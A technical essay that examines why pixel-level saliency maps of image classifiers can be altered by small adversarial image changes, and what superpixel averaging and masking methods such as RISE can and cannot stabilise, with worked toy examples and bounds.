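# Adversarial fragility of pixel-level saliency maps, and what region averaging and masking change

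## Three kinds of saliency map and the claim about their fragility

An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one number for each category on a fixed list. The input is a set of pixel intensities, and a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, a common size, has 150,528 of them. The network uses these to compute a raw score for each category, and a last step usually rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest number is the predicted class. The output doesn't show which part of the picture produced it.

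Saliency maps are one attempt to fill that gap. A saliency map is an array that scores each pixel by how much it mattered to the classifier's output. People usually view it as a heatmap, with the scores shown as colours. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) examined a standard classifier, ResNet-50, that had detected a cow in a photograph of sheep. The high scores in their map for "cow" were on a black sheep, and they suspected that the training pictures had included few black sheep.

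A map that exposes a mistake in this way is useful only if it is reliable. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) consider a doctor who relies on such a map to make a clinical decision. They show that a barely visible change to an image can alter its map almost arbitrarily while the predicted class stays the same. One explanation for this fragility is that many methods score each pixel separately and so produce fragmented heatmaps. If that is right, averaging the scores over regions, or masking whole areas of the image at a time, should remove the fragility.

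### How the methods work

The explanation covers pixel-level, mask-based and region-averaged maps. It does not cover low-resolution maps such as Grad-CAM, but they belong in the comparison because they too vary smoothly across the image. Below, $f(x)$ is the classifier's score for the class in question on image $x$, and $h(x)$ is the saliency map.

Pixel-level methods put no constraint on how the scores of neighbouring pixels relate. The simplest is the gradient,

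$$h(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}(x),$$

which measures how fast the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. One backward pass through the network is enough to compute it. The gradient can miss a feature on which the output plainly depends, and Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, illustrate this with a single input and the function $f(x) = 1 - e^{-5x}$. Moving the input from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, yet the slope at 1 is only 0.034, so the gradient rates the input as nearly irrelevant. Integrated gradients avoids the problem by averaging the gradient along a straight line from a baseline image $\bar{x}$, often all black, to the image itself:

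$$h(x) = (x - \bar{x}) \odot \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f(\bar{x} + t(x - \bar{x}))}{\partial x}\,dt,$$

where $\odot$ means pixel-by-pixel multiplication. The scores then add up to $f(x) - f(\bar{x})$, which in the example is the full 0.993.

Layer-wise relevance propagation starts from the output and works backwards. At each layer it divides the relevance $R_j$ of a neuron among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each of them contributed. A common rule counts positive weights only:

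$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{x_i\, w_{ij}^{+}}{\sum_{i'} x_{i'}\, w_{i'j}^{+}}\, R_j,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of neuron $i$ and $w_{ij}$ the weight of its connection to neuron $j$. The total stays the same from layer to layer until it reaches the pixels.

Low-resolution methods stop short of the pixels. Class activation maps and their generalisation, Grad-CAM, use the last convolutional layer, where the network represents the image as a coarse grid with many channels $A^k$, each responding to a different feature. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over the grid to get one weight per channel, $\alpha_k$, and takes the weighted sum

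$$\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big),$$

where ReLU sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges the grid to the size of the image, so that pixels close together get similar scores.

Mask-based methods hide parts of the image and score them by how the output changes. Occlusion, the oldest, slides a patch across the image and records $f(x)$ minus the score with the patch hidden. LIME uses a segmentation algorithm to divide the image into superpixels, which are connected groups of similar pixels. It then switches superpixels on and off at random and fits a linear model to the resulting outputs. Each superpixel's score is its coefficient in that model. Learned-mask methods optimise a smooth mask to suppress the class score as much as possible while hiding as little of the image as possible. A later variant trains a second network to predict such a mask in one pass.

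RISE, the method of Petsiuk and colleagues, scores a pixel $\lambda$ by the average class score over random masks $M$ that leave it visible:

$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\big].$$

The masks begin as grids of 7 by 7 cells, each on or off with equal probability. Bilinear interpolation enlarges them until each cell spans 32 pixels, and a random shift moves the cell borders. The map is a sum of these masks, each weighted by the network's score for the masked image. It uses 4,000 masks for one network and 8,000 for another. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that the formula above is exact only if one ignores the enlargement, which produces partly transparent pixels. The enlargement also makes the map smooth, although using too few masks can still leave noise in it.

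Region-averaged methods take an existing pixel-level map and replace every score by the mean over its superpixel $R$:

$$\bar{h}_i = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{j \in R} h_j.$$

XRAI averages integrated-gradients scores over superpixels, and SWAG does the same with gradients. LIME also uses superpixels, but it hides them and runs the network again.

### The explanation attack

An ordinary adversarial example is an image altered very slightly so that the classifier gets it wrong. An explanation attack instead changes the saliency map while keeping the predicted class the same. In the survey by Baniecki and Biecek (2023), *Adversarial attacks and defenses in explainable artificial intelligence*, no pixel intensity in the altered image $x'$ may differ from that in the original $x$ by more than $\epsilon$, or $\|x - x'\|_\infty \le \epsilon$. The classifier must assign $x'$ to the same class as $x$, and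 the saliency maps for the two images must differ visibly.

Dombrowski and colleagues apply a stricter test, which requires all class probabilities to stay roughly constant. The new map must also resemble a target the attacker picked beforehand, whereas an untargeted attack only has to disrupt the original map.

An attacker usually finds $x'$ by changing the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that changes the map fastest, while checking that the total change stays within the limit and the predicted class stays the same. Calculating that direction requires differentiating the map, so the attacker needs the network's weights and the explanation method. Baniecki and Biecek credit the first attack of this kind to Ghorbani and colleagues, and list later ones that work without access to the network. Their survey also covers attacks that tamper with the network or its training data rather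 than the image.

How well a defence works can depend on how much the attacker knows about the explanation method. If a hospital averages its maps over superpixels, an image optimised against the unaveraged map may well fail to change the averaged one, but an attacker who knows about the averaging can optimise against the averaged map directly. This is called an adaptive attack. Attacks that ignore the averaging are an easier test of the defence, and random noise is easier still because it isn't optimised to change the map at all.

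### The claim and its sources

Boubekki, Fadel and Mair (2024) write in the introduction to *Leveraging Activations for Superpixel Explanations* that saliency methods may treat adjacent pixels independently. This leads to discontinuous heatmaps, which "might make them sensitive to adversarial attacks". Masking avoids this weakness but lowers the resolution. Averaging a pixel-level map over superpixels is a compromise between the two approaches.

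The "may" and the "might" are later dropped. The sentence about masking has no such hedge. In their review of related work, Boubekki and colleagues call RISE robust to pixel-based adversarial attacks and list sensitivity to attack as a drawback of pixel-level resolution itself. This also changes the explanation slightly, since it attributes the fragility to fine resolution instead of discontinuity.

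"Independently" also cannot be taken quite literally, because the network's layers mix pixel values, so the gradient at one pixel depends on the values of many others. The weaker reading worth testing is that pixel-level methods have no rule forcing neighbouring scores to agree.

Boubekki and colleagues cite other work for each step, but that work supports them less than one might expect. For the link between discontinuous heatmaps and attacks, they cite Dombrowski and colleagues, who do show that attacks succeed. But Dombrowski and colleagues attribute this to curvature, meaning how fast the gradient of the classifier's output changes direction as the image changes, and their theorem does not compare neighbouring pixels.

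The reference for the drawback of pixel-level resolution is Etmann, Lunz and colleagues (2019), *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability*. Their attacks are ordinary ones, aimed at the predicted class. They asked why networks that resist such attacks have gradient maps that look more like the image, and measured the likeness by

$$\alpha(x) = \frac{|\langle x, \nabla f(x)\rangle|}{\|\nabla f(x)\|}.$$

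On the ImageNet photograph collection, the median of this quantity rose with the median size of the change needed to flip the class. This finding links the appearance of a map to the robustness of the prediction, which is separate from the map's own stability under an explanation attack.

Petsiuk and colleagues warn that masking pixels independently "may cause adversarial effects". They mean that the classifier's confidence can swing when a mask alters many scattered pixels, not that saliency maps are fragile. This is one of their reasons for using coarse masks. The other is that a coarse grid allows far fewer masks, so a sample of them gives a better estimate. They tested their maps by deleting and inserting the highest-scoring pixels and by checking whether the peak fell inside a hand-drawn box around the object, but they did not test them against adversarial attacks.

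Boubekki and colleagues do not either. Their paper introduces superpixels derived from the network's internal activity. It tests whether these pick out meaningful parts of an image, how averaging over them affects a standard score for saliency maps, and how well the averaged maps locate birds in photographs. On the strictest localisation test, averaging raised the score of one Grad-CAM variant by 21.1 percentage points from a base of 9.9. That is a good reason to average over superpixels, whether or not the remark about attacks is true.

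### Rough maps and maps that jump

Much of the argument rests on the word "discontinuous", which can refer to two different things.

It can mean spatial roughness, where neighbouring pixels in a map have very different scores. The map of a single image is enough to show this. In the gradient map of a photographed dog, a pixel on the ear might score 0.9 and the pixel beside it −0.7, although both are the same brown. Etmann and colleagues describe this roughness when they call the gradient maps of ordinary networks "very unstructured".

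Fragility can also mean an input jump, a large change in the map caused by a very small change in the image. Observing one requires comparing the maps of two images. Dombrowski and colleagues made a barely visible change to a picture of a dog, and its map then resembled that of a cat picture.

Mathematicians would normally have the second sense in mind. Sarpong and Commey list continuity among the properties that one might want from a saliency method, along with a stronger one, Lipschitz stability, which requires some finite number $L$ such that

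$$\|h(x_1) - h(x_2)\| \le L\,\|x_1 - x_2\|$$

for every pair of images. Here $x_1$ and $x_2$ are whole images, and the condition places no limit on the difference between two neighbouring scores within a map. Continuity alone does not promise much. Sarpong and Commey class integrated gradients as continuous, and yet it is among the methods that Dombrowski and colleagues manipulated. A map can change without a break and still change very steeply, and for a user looking at the result the difference is academic.

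Roughness and jumps can also occur separately. Etmann and colleagues use a linear classifier as a toy case, with score $f(x) = \langle x, z\rangle$ for a fixed array of weights $z$. Its gradient map is $z$ for every image. If the weights alternate between +1 and −1 from pixel to pixel, the map is about as rough as possible, but changing the image doesn't change it.

An example of the opposite case is a classifier that scores an image by the average brightness of its left or right half, whichever is brighter. The gradient map is uniform over the brighter half and zero over the other, so neighbouring pixels have the same value except across the middle line. If the two halves are almost equally bright, an imperceptible brightening of the darker half moves the entire map to that half but hardly changes the score.

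Trained networks are neither of these toy examples, but their saliency maps might still be both rough across pixels and prone to jump when the image changes, either because one property produces the other or because both have a common source. The claim is right only if the roughness causes the jumps. In that case, smoothing a map across pixels should keep it stable when the image changes, even against an attacker who knows about the smoothing.

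## Theory: why a barely changed image can get a very different gradient map

The classifier that scores an image by its brighter half becomes simpler still when the image has only two pixels. Its score is then the intensity of the brighter one, $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$. Pixel intensities are never negative, so a small ReLU network computes this score exactly:

$$\max(x_1, x_2) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2) + \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2).$$

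For the image (0.501, 0.500), the score is 0.501. A slight increase in the first pixel's brightness raises the score by the same amount, and a slight increase in the second's has no effect, so the gradient map is (1, 0). For the image (0.500, 0.501), the score is still 0.501, but the map is (0, 1). Each pixel has changed by only 0.001, about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level intensity scale, but all the saliency has moved to the other pixel.

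The change in the map is 1,000 times as long as the change in the image. If the two pixels differ by 0.0001 instead, the ratio is 10,000. The ratio grows without limit as the difference shrinks, so the map has no finite Lipschitz constant.

The averaging in integrated gradients usually smooths out such a jump, but here it doesn't when the baseline is all black. The line from (0, 0) to (0.501, 0.500) stays on the side where the first pixel is brighter, so the map is (0.501, 0), while the other image gets (0, 0.501). With the baseline moved to (0.2, 0), the averaging does smooth the jump, and the two maps become (0.301, 0) and (0.299, 0.002). The continuity that Sarpong and Commey attribute to integrated gradients therefore doesn't hold for all ReLU networks.

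Both gradient maps are correct, since each shows which pixel the score depends on at that image. *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile* (Ghorbani, Abid and Zou, 2017) makes the same point about real networks. The gradient correctly measures the network's local sensitivity before and after the change, and the maps differ because that sensitivity changed.

### Linear pieces and their borders

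The example is a small case of how every ReLU network works. *Locally Linear Attributes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2020) explains that the whole network behaves linearly as long as no ReLU unit switches between passing its input on and outputting zero. The paper illustrates this with a network for a version of the XOR problem, which asks whether exactly one of two inputs is on. The network divides the plane of possible inputs into three regions and applies a different linear formula in each.

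*Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (2018) gives the general definition. Finitely many polytopes, which are regions with flat sides, fill the input space, and on region $r$ the score is

$$f(x) = \langle w_r, x\rangle + b_r.$$

The gradient map is then $w_r$ for every image in the region, and it switches to the next region's weights when the image crosses a border. The score doesn't jump there, because the two formulas agree along the border. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) uses the constant gradient inside each region to guarantee stable derivatives and tries to enlarge the regions by training, partly because gradient-based explanations are so unstable.

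How much the map changes at a border depends on the unit that switches. In a network with one hidden layer,

$$f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(\langle w_j, x\rangle + b_j),$$

the gradient is the sum of $v_j w_j$ over the active units, and a unit that switches on adds its own $v_j w_j$. In the two-pixel example a single unit contributes (1, −1), which is enough to turn (0, 1) into (1, 0). A network with thousands of units usually gets only a small part of its map from any one of them. To redraw the map, the image has to cross many borders or a few that matter unusually much.

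Greater depth makes a network's gradient more sensitive to small input changes, at least before training. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) built networks with random weights, a single number as input and 200 ReLU units in each layer, and computed the gradient at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2. Nearby inputs had similar gradients when the network had one hidden layer, but with 24 layers the gradients looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

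Their explanation is a count of paths. A path from input to output contributes to the gradient only if every unit along it is active. Suppose that half the units in each layer are active for any one input and a quarter are active for both of two inputs. Over $L$ layers, the share of one input's active paths that are also active for the other is

$$\frac{(1/4)^L}{(1/2)^L} = \frac{1}{2^L},$$

and this is also the correlation between the two gradients. After 24 layers it is about one in 17 million. Residual networks, in which each block of layers adds its output to its input, lose correlation far more slowly. With batch normalisation, a standard rescaling of each layer's values, the correlation falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{L}$. For a 100-layer network of this kind the theory predicts 0.1, or 0.7 if the network scales down each block's contribution to a tenth.

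An image and its barely altered copy share nearly all their active units. This violates the formula's assumption that a quarter of the units are active for both inputs, so the formula can't predict how much their maps will differ. Balduzzi and colleagues also expect training to reduce the shattering. Their result makes large jumps in the input gradient plausible in deep networks, but it doesn't establish how large they are in a trained one.

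### The matrix of second derivatives

If the network were smooth, calculus would give the change in the gradient directly. For a small change $\delta$ in the image,

$$\nabla f(x + \delta) - \nabla f(x) \approx H\delta, \qquad H_{ij} = \frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j}.$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives. Its entry $H_{ij}$ is the rate at which pixel $i$'s score changes when pixel $j$ changes. Ghorbani and colleagues use this approximation to explain why explanation attacks work. The attack needs some non-linearity, because a linear classifier has a constant map and so $H = 0$.

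A ReLU network also has $H = 0$ inside every region, and at the borders $H$ doesn't exist. The approximation therefore misses exactly the jumps that matter. The usual way round this is to replace ReLU with softplus,

$$\mathrm{softplus}_\beta(u) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log(1 + e^{\beta u}),$$

which rounds off the corner at zero. The larger $\beta$ is, the sharper the bend and the closer the match to ReLU. Ghorbani and colleagues make this replacement when they calculate their attacks, and the images they obtain also work against the original ReLU network.

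Their simplest model is one set of weights followed by a smooth curve $g$, so that $f(x) = g(\langle w, x\rangle)$. Differentiating once gives the map $g'(\langle w, x\rangle)\,w$, and differentiating again gives $H = g''(\langle w, x\rangle)\,w w^\top$. Dividing the change in pixel $i$'s score by the score itself leaves

$$\frac{(H\delta)_i}{(\nabla f)_i} = \langle w, \delta\rangle\,\frac{g''(\langle w, x\rangle)}{g'(\langle w, x\rangle)}.$$

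An attacker who can change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ maximizes $\langle w, \delta\rangle$ by moving every pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign. Then $\langle w, \delta\rangle = \epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$, the L1 norm, is the sum of the weights' absolute values.

Ghorbani and colleagues treat the Euclidean length of $w$ as fixed, because penalties during training limit it. The L1 norm can still grow with the number of pixels. If $w$ has length 1 and entries of equal size, its L1 norm is $\sqrt{d}$ for $d$ inputs. That is about 55 for a 32 by 32 colour image, which has 3,072 inputs, and about 388 for a standard 224 by 224 one, which has 150,528. Tiny changes to many inputs add up, and the relative change in the map grows with their total effect.

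The growth depends on Ghorbani and colleagues' assumption that the length of the image vector stays fixed as $d$ grows. A typical pixel value then shrinks as $1/\sqrt{d}$, so an unchanged $\epsilon$ grows relative to the pixels it alters. If $\epsilon$ shrinks in proportion to the pixels, the growth cancels exactly. In their experiments, the maps of small pictures resisted attack better than those of large ones, as the argument predicts, but the two sets of pictures also went through different networks.

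A more serious gap is that every pixel's score changes by the same proportion, because the right-hand side of the last formula doesn't contain $i$. The map gets stronger or weaker, but its pattern remains that of $w$. Ghorbani and colleagues divide each map by its total before comparing it with another, which removes the only change this model produces.

Redrawing a map takes at least two hidden units, and the appendix to their paper has the formulas. For $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,g(\langle w_j, x\rangle)$ the map and its change are

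$$\nabla f = \sum_j v_j\,g'(\langle w_j, x\rangle)\,w_j, \qquad H\delta = \sum_j v_j\,g''(\langle w_j, x\rangle)\,\langle w_j, \delta\rangle\,w_j.$$

The map is a sum of fixed patterns $w_j$, and changing the image changes how much each pattern contributes. If the patterns are orthogonal, the image change of a given length that alters the map most is along the single pattern $w_k$ with the largest value of $|v_k\,g''(\langle w_k, x\rangle)|\,\|w_k\|^2$. The change that alters the score most is along the gradient, which generally combines many patterns.

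The map can change while the prediction stays the same because these two directions can differ. In the one-layer model they coincide, so any attack on the map also changes the score. Ghorbani and colleagues measured the angle between them for 1,000 small photographs in a trained network and found that the directions can be nearly perpendicular.

### Curvature of the surfaces of equal output

Dombrowski and colleagues consider only changes that leave the output unchanged. All images with the same score form a $(d - 1)$-dimensional surface in the space of images, like a contour line on a map. The gradient at each image is perpendicular to the surface through it, so if the gradient turns sharply along the surface, the surface must bend sharply there.

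Their theorem makes this precise for networks with softplus units. It uses the gradient map scaled to length 1, $h(x) = \nabla f(x)/\|\nabla f(x)\|$, which keeps the relative importance of the pixels. For two nearby images $x$ and $x'$ on the same surface,

$$\|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; |\lambda_{\max}|\,d_g(x, x') \;\le\; \beta C\,d_g(x, x').$$

Here $d_g(x, x')$ is the geodesic distance, the length of the shortest path between the two images along the surface. At each point the surface has $d - 1$ principal curvatures, the rates at which the perpendicular turns as one moves in each of $d - 1$ special directions. The largest of these in absolute value, anywhere in the neighbourhood, is $\lambda_{\max}$. The parameter $\beta$ is the sharpness of the softplus bend, and the constant $C$ depends on the network's weights.

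The proof first bounds the size of the Hessian by $\beta\tilde{C}$, where $\tilde{C}$ is a sum with one term per layer, each a product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Dividing by $c$, the smallest length of the gradient in the neighbourhood, turns this into a bound on the curvature, so $C = \tilde{C}/c$. Adding up how much the gradient turns along the shortest route then gives the theorem. A small $c$ weakens the bound, because a small change to a short gradient can greatly change its direction.

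The two-pixel classifier shows how the theorem behaves. With softplus in place of the ReLU that switches, the score becomes

$$f_\beta(x) = x_2 + \mathrm{softplus}_\beta(x_1 - x_2),$$

which still treats both pixels alike, so (0.501, 0.500) and (0.500, 0.501) lie on the same curve of equal output. The curve bends most where the pixels are equal, and its curvature there is $\beta/\sqrt{2}$. The second image's map is always the mirror image of the first's.

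| $\beta$ | Gradient map of (0.501, 0.500) | Change in the length-1 map | Bound $\lvert\lambda_{\max}\rvert\,d_g$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.500, 0.500) | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| 100 | (0.525, 0.475) | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1,000 | (0.731, 0.269) | 0.84 | 1.04 |
| 10,000 | (1.000, 0.000) | 1.41 | 13.4 |

When $\beta$ is low, the curve bends gently, the map hardly changes, and the bound is almost exact. As $\beta$ rises, the curve approaches the right-angled corner of the original maximum, and the map eventually shifts completely from one pixel to the other. This suggests lowering $\beta$ as a defence, which Dombrowski and colleagues went on to test.

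The bound in the last row is too large to be useful, because two arrows of length 1 can never differ by more than 2. For a true ReLU network, the curvature at a corner is infinite, so the theorem gives no limit.

### What the bounds can't show

A low upper bound of this kind would prove that no attack of a given size can change the map much, but a high one doesn't prove that an attack exists. Dombrowski and colleagues cautiously call large curvature "one important culprit". Their theorem covers only the gradient, although they expect similar results for layer-wise relevance propagation because their attacks also work on it.

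For realistic networks the ceilings can be absurdly high. Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, define normalised curvature as the size of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient. If it never exceeds $\kappa$, they show that a change $\delta$ in the image alters the gradient, relative to its original length, by at most

$$\|\delta\|\,\kappa\,e^{\|\delta\|\kappa},$$

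whether or not the output stays the same. They measured an average of about 271 in a standard network trained on small photographs, and the maximum can only be higher. For a change of length 0.1, the largest they tried, the formula then permits the gradient to change by more than ten trillion times its own length.

A rougher version, $\|\delta\|$ times the curvature at the image itself, gives about 27. When Srinivas and colleagues added random noise to their images, the measured changes followed this formula's trend. This is some evidence that curvature governs how quickly maps change in practice, but it doesn't cover adversarial attacks.

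Ghorbani and colleagues also propose an upper bound, but it is faulty. They bound the Lipschitz constant of the gradient by multiplying one factor per layer, and each factor includes the Lipschitz constant of that layer's $g'$. A linear layer has a constant $g'$, so its factor makes the whole product zero, even though a network with one linear and one curved layer has a gradient that changes. Ghorbani and colleagues call the calculation suggestive and add that such bounds are rarely tight. Dombrowski and colleagues avoid the error by adding the layers' contributions together.

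This theory doesn't establish whether an ordinary photograph lies close enough to the right borders for a small change to produce a very different gradient map. Finding out requires searching for such a change and examining the resulting map.

### Where spatial roughness comes from

The gradient has no rule that ties neighbouring pixels' saliency scores together, and training does not supply one. Neighbouring pixels in photographs usually have almost the same value. If two were identical in every training picture, their weights would affect a linear classifier's output only through their sum, so weights of 5 and −4 would give the same outputs as 0.5 and 0.5. Unless training penalised large weights, it would not favour the even pair over the uneven one, which makes a rough map.

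Networks shrink an image as they process it, which adds a regular pattern to the gradient map. Max-pooling keeps only the largest value in each small block, so on the backward pass that value receives the whole gradient and the others receive zero. Average-pooling would divide the gradient equally. Striding, in which a filter moves several pixels at a time, also distributes the gradient unevenly. A filter three pixels wide that moves two pixels at a time covers some pixels twice and their neighbours once, so even equal weights produce alternating scores.

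In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) measured these patterns by splitting saliency maps into spatial frequencies. Low frequencies are broad patches, and high frequencies are differences from pixel to pixel. Averaged over 1,000 photographs, gradient-based methods produced maps with more high-frequency content than mask-based methods such as RISE and occlusion, with Grad-CAM in between.

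In a ResNet-50, the gradient's high-frequency content jumped at each max-pooling step of the backward pass. An untrained copy of the network showed much the same trend, so the architecture produces a good part of the roughness even before training. Replacing max-pooling with average-pooling brought the high-frequency content well below that of the original network.

They go further and treat the high frequencies as noise. The gradient predicts how the output will respond to a small change in the image, and this prediction stayed almost as accurate after they filtered out the high frequencies. The strength of this evidence depends on the changes they applied, because fine detail in the gradient doesn't affect the prediction for a change that varies smoothly across the image, and an attacker can choose a change for which the fine detail matters.

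Muzellec and colleagues also cite the work on shattered gradients among findings consistent with their own. That work compares gradients at neighbouring points along a line, where each point is a whole input to the network. The "spatial structure" lost there is the resemblance between gradients at nearby inputs. The work does not compare neighbouring pixels within one map, so it does not establish a third source of roughness.

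### Shuffling the pixels

The explanations of input jumps so far involve weights, second derivatives, curvature and distances between images. None of them uses the position of a pixel. To see this, choose any reordering of the pixels, write it as a matrix $P$, and apply it to every image, so that $x$ becomes $z = Px$. Then build a network that undoes the reordering before it does anything else, $f_P(z) = f(P^\top z)$. It gives each shuffled picture the score that the original network gave the original picture. Its gradient and Hessian are

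$$\nabla f_P(z) = P\,\nabla f(x), \qquad H_P = P H P^\top.$$

The shuffled map contains the same scores in different places. Reordering the entries of a vector changes neither its length nor the sum of their absolute values, so $\|w\|_1$ and the length of $H\delta$ stay the same. The surfaces of equal output only have their axes relabelled, so their principal curvatures and geodesic distances don't change. $C$ is also unchanged, because the first layer's weights have only changed places. Both theories therefore predict the same fragility as before.

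The attacks also carry over. If $\delta$ substantially changes the original map, $P\delta$ does the same to the shuffled one, with the same largest change to any image pixel and the same predicted class. The same share of top-scoring pixels remains top-scoring after either attack.

Reordering the pixels can greatly change a map's spatial roughness without making the map any easier or harder to attack. For example, a map whose scores rise evenly from left to right is very smooth, but randomly shuffling its pixels makes it look like static.

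This rules out roughness as a cause in either theory, but rough maps and input jumps could still tend to occur together. The shuffled network is no longer an ordinary convolutional network. In an ordinary one, the filters and pooling blocks depend on which pixels are adjacent, and these components might produce both properties.

Max-pooling is a good candidate for a shared cause of roughness and fragility. The two-pixel classifier is a max-pooling block with two inputs. Its map is rough because the brighter pixel gets all the gradient and its neighbour gets none, and it jumps because a tiny change can switch which pixel is brighter. An average-pooling block, $f(x) = (x_1 + x_2)/2$, has the map (0.5, 0.5) for every image, so its map is smooth and cannot jump. In a network that uses a lot of max-pooling, roughness would then accompany fragility without causing it.

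If that is right, removing only the roughness should not reliably improve stability. Muzellec and colleagues measured the distance between an image's maps before and after adding noise, though only random noise. A lower distance means a more stable map. Filtering the high frequencies out of the gradient reduced the distance from 0.67 to 0.53. The same filtering raised it slightly for integrated gradients, from 0.72 to 0.76. RISE, whose maps are smooth by construction, scored 0.55.

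## Theory: what region averaging and masking can hold steady

The gradient map of $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$ can jump from (1, 0) to (0, 1) after a tiny change to the image. If both pixels belong to one superpixel, averaging turns both maps into (0.5, 0.5), so the jump disappears. Averaging removes changes that cancel within a region, but not changes to the region's average. How much it helps therefore depends on how much of the change in the map cancels within regions.

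### Averaging as a projection

*A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (Gong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) writes the averaging as multiplication by a matrix $\kappa$. Its entry $\kappa_{ij}$ is $1/|R|$ if pixels $i$ and $j$ are both in region $R$, and zero if they are in different regions. For the gradient, a region's mean score is the rate at which the class score rises per unit of total brightness added evenly across the region's pixels.

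Averaging twice has the same effect as averaging once, so $\kappa^2 = \kappa$. The matrix is also symmetric, so it is an orthogonal projection that sends each map to the nearest map that is constant inside every region.

Let $D$ be the difference between two maps, and $\bar{D}_R$ its mean over region $R$. Within that region,

$$\sum_{i \in R} D_i^2 = |R|\,\bar{D}_R^2 + \sum_{i \in R} (D_i - \bar{D}_R)^2.$$

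There is no cross term, because deviations from a mean add up to zero. The last sum is the number of pixels times the variance of $D$ inside the region. Adding up the regions gives

$$\|D\|^2 = \|\kappa D\|^2 + \sum_R |R|\,\mathrm{Var}_R(D).$$

The squared change in the original map equals the squared change in the averaged map plus the variance of the change within regions. Variance is never negative, so the averaged map can't change by more than the original.

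Gong and colleagues prove this identity for one image and two networks, the trained network and the ideal one that unlimited data and perfect training would produce. They use it to argue that averaged maps depend less on chance effects of training, and they leave changes to the image for future work. But the derivation requires only two arrays of scores and one partition into regions. The identity therefore also holds when $D$ is $h(x') - h(x)$, the change in one network's map when an attacker alters the image, as long as the partition stays fixed.

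If the network is smooth, a small change $\delta$ in the image alters the averaged gradient map by about $\kappa H\delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives. For the network with one hidden layer, $f(x) = \sum_j v_j\,g(\langle w_j, x\rangle)$, this is

$$\kappa H\delta = \sum_j v_j\,g''(\langle w_j, x\rangle)\,\langle w_j, \delta\rangle\,\kappa w_j.$$

Averaging replaces each pattern $w_j$ with its region means. It does not change the factors multiplying the pattern, which depend on the bend of $g$ and on the attacker's choice of $\delta$. An adaptive attacker can look for patterns that averaging does not cancel, such as one that is positive over most of a region.

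### Independent and shared changes

Suppose a region has 100 pixels whose scores change independently, each by a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation $\sigma$. The change in the region's mean score then has standard deviation $\sigma/10$. If every score instead rises by the same amount, the mean rises by that amount too, so averaging does not reduce the change.

Most cases lie in between. If each pair of pixels in a region of $n$ has correlation $\rho$ between its changes, the mean has variance

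$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1 - \rho}{n}\right).$$

With 100 pixels and a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation falls to $0.33\,\sigma$, a threefold reduction instead of a tenfold one. Enlarging the region to 10,000 pixels lowers it only to $0.32\,\sigma$.

Gong and colleagues suggest that the noise inside a superpixel could be nearly independent from pixel to pixel, because the segmentation algorithm doesn't use the network's errors. But that makes the choice of regions independent of the noise, not the noise at one pixel independent of the noise at the next. Even if the suggestion is right for differences between trained networks, it doesn't apply to an attack, because an attacker can look for a change that the pixels of a region share.

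Averaging can fail completely for the classifier that scores an image by its brighter half. With four pixels, its score is

$$f(x) = \max\left(\frac{x_1 + x_2}{2}, \frac{x_3 + x_4}{2}\right).$$

For the image (0.501, 0.501, 0.500, 0.500), the score is 0.501 and the gradient map is (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0). For (0.500, 0.500, 0.501, 0.501), the score is again 0.501, but the map is (0, 0, 0.5, 0.5). The natural regions are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, since the pixels in each pair have the same intensity. Both maps are constant within these regions, so averaging doesn't change them.

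In the identity, $D = (-0.5, -0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$ has length 1 and no variance inside either region. The change to the image has length 0.002, so the map has changed 500 times as much as the image. Halving the change to the image while still crossing the border doubles this ratio. Averaging can reduce such a ratio, but it can't guarantee an upper limit on it for a ReLU network.

Averaging over {1, 3} and {2, 4} instead would remove the jump, because both images would then get the map (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25). Averaging over the whole image would do the same. The map would then be stable, but only because averaging had removed the information users want about which half of the image determined the score.

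Real networks can have both kinds of jump. When max-pooling in an early layer switches between neighbouring pixels, the saliency may well stay inside one superpixel, and averaging then removes much of the change. In a late layer, each grid cell draws on a large area of the image, so a switch between two cells can shift the saliency from one object to another, and a reasonable segmentation would put those objects in different superpixels.

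### Cancelled scores and moving regions

Gradient scores can be positive or negative, so averaging can cancel the scores along with the noise. For example, averaging the map (0.9, −0.7, 0.15, 0.15) over the same regions {1, 2} and {3, 4} gives (0.1, 0.1, 0.15, 0.15), which ranks the region with the two scores of largest magnitude below the other one.

If the first two scores each rise by 0.1, the original map becomes (1.0, −0.6, 0.15, 0.15), a change of 12% of its length. The averaged map becomes (0.2, 0.2, 0.15, 0.15), a change of 55% of its length, and the order of the regions reverses. The two changes are equal in absolute terms, as the identity requires for a shared change. The change to the averaged map is proportionally larger because cancellation had already removed most of that map's length.

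Taking absolute values before averaging avoids the cancellation, and the identity then applies to the changes in the absolute scores. However, absolute scores do not distinguish pixels that raise the class score from pixels that lower it.

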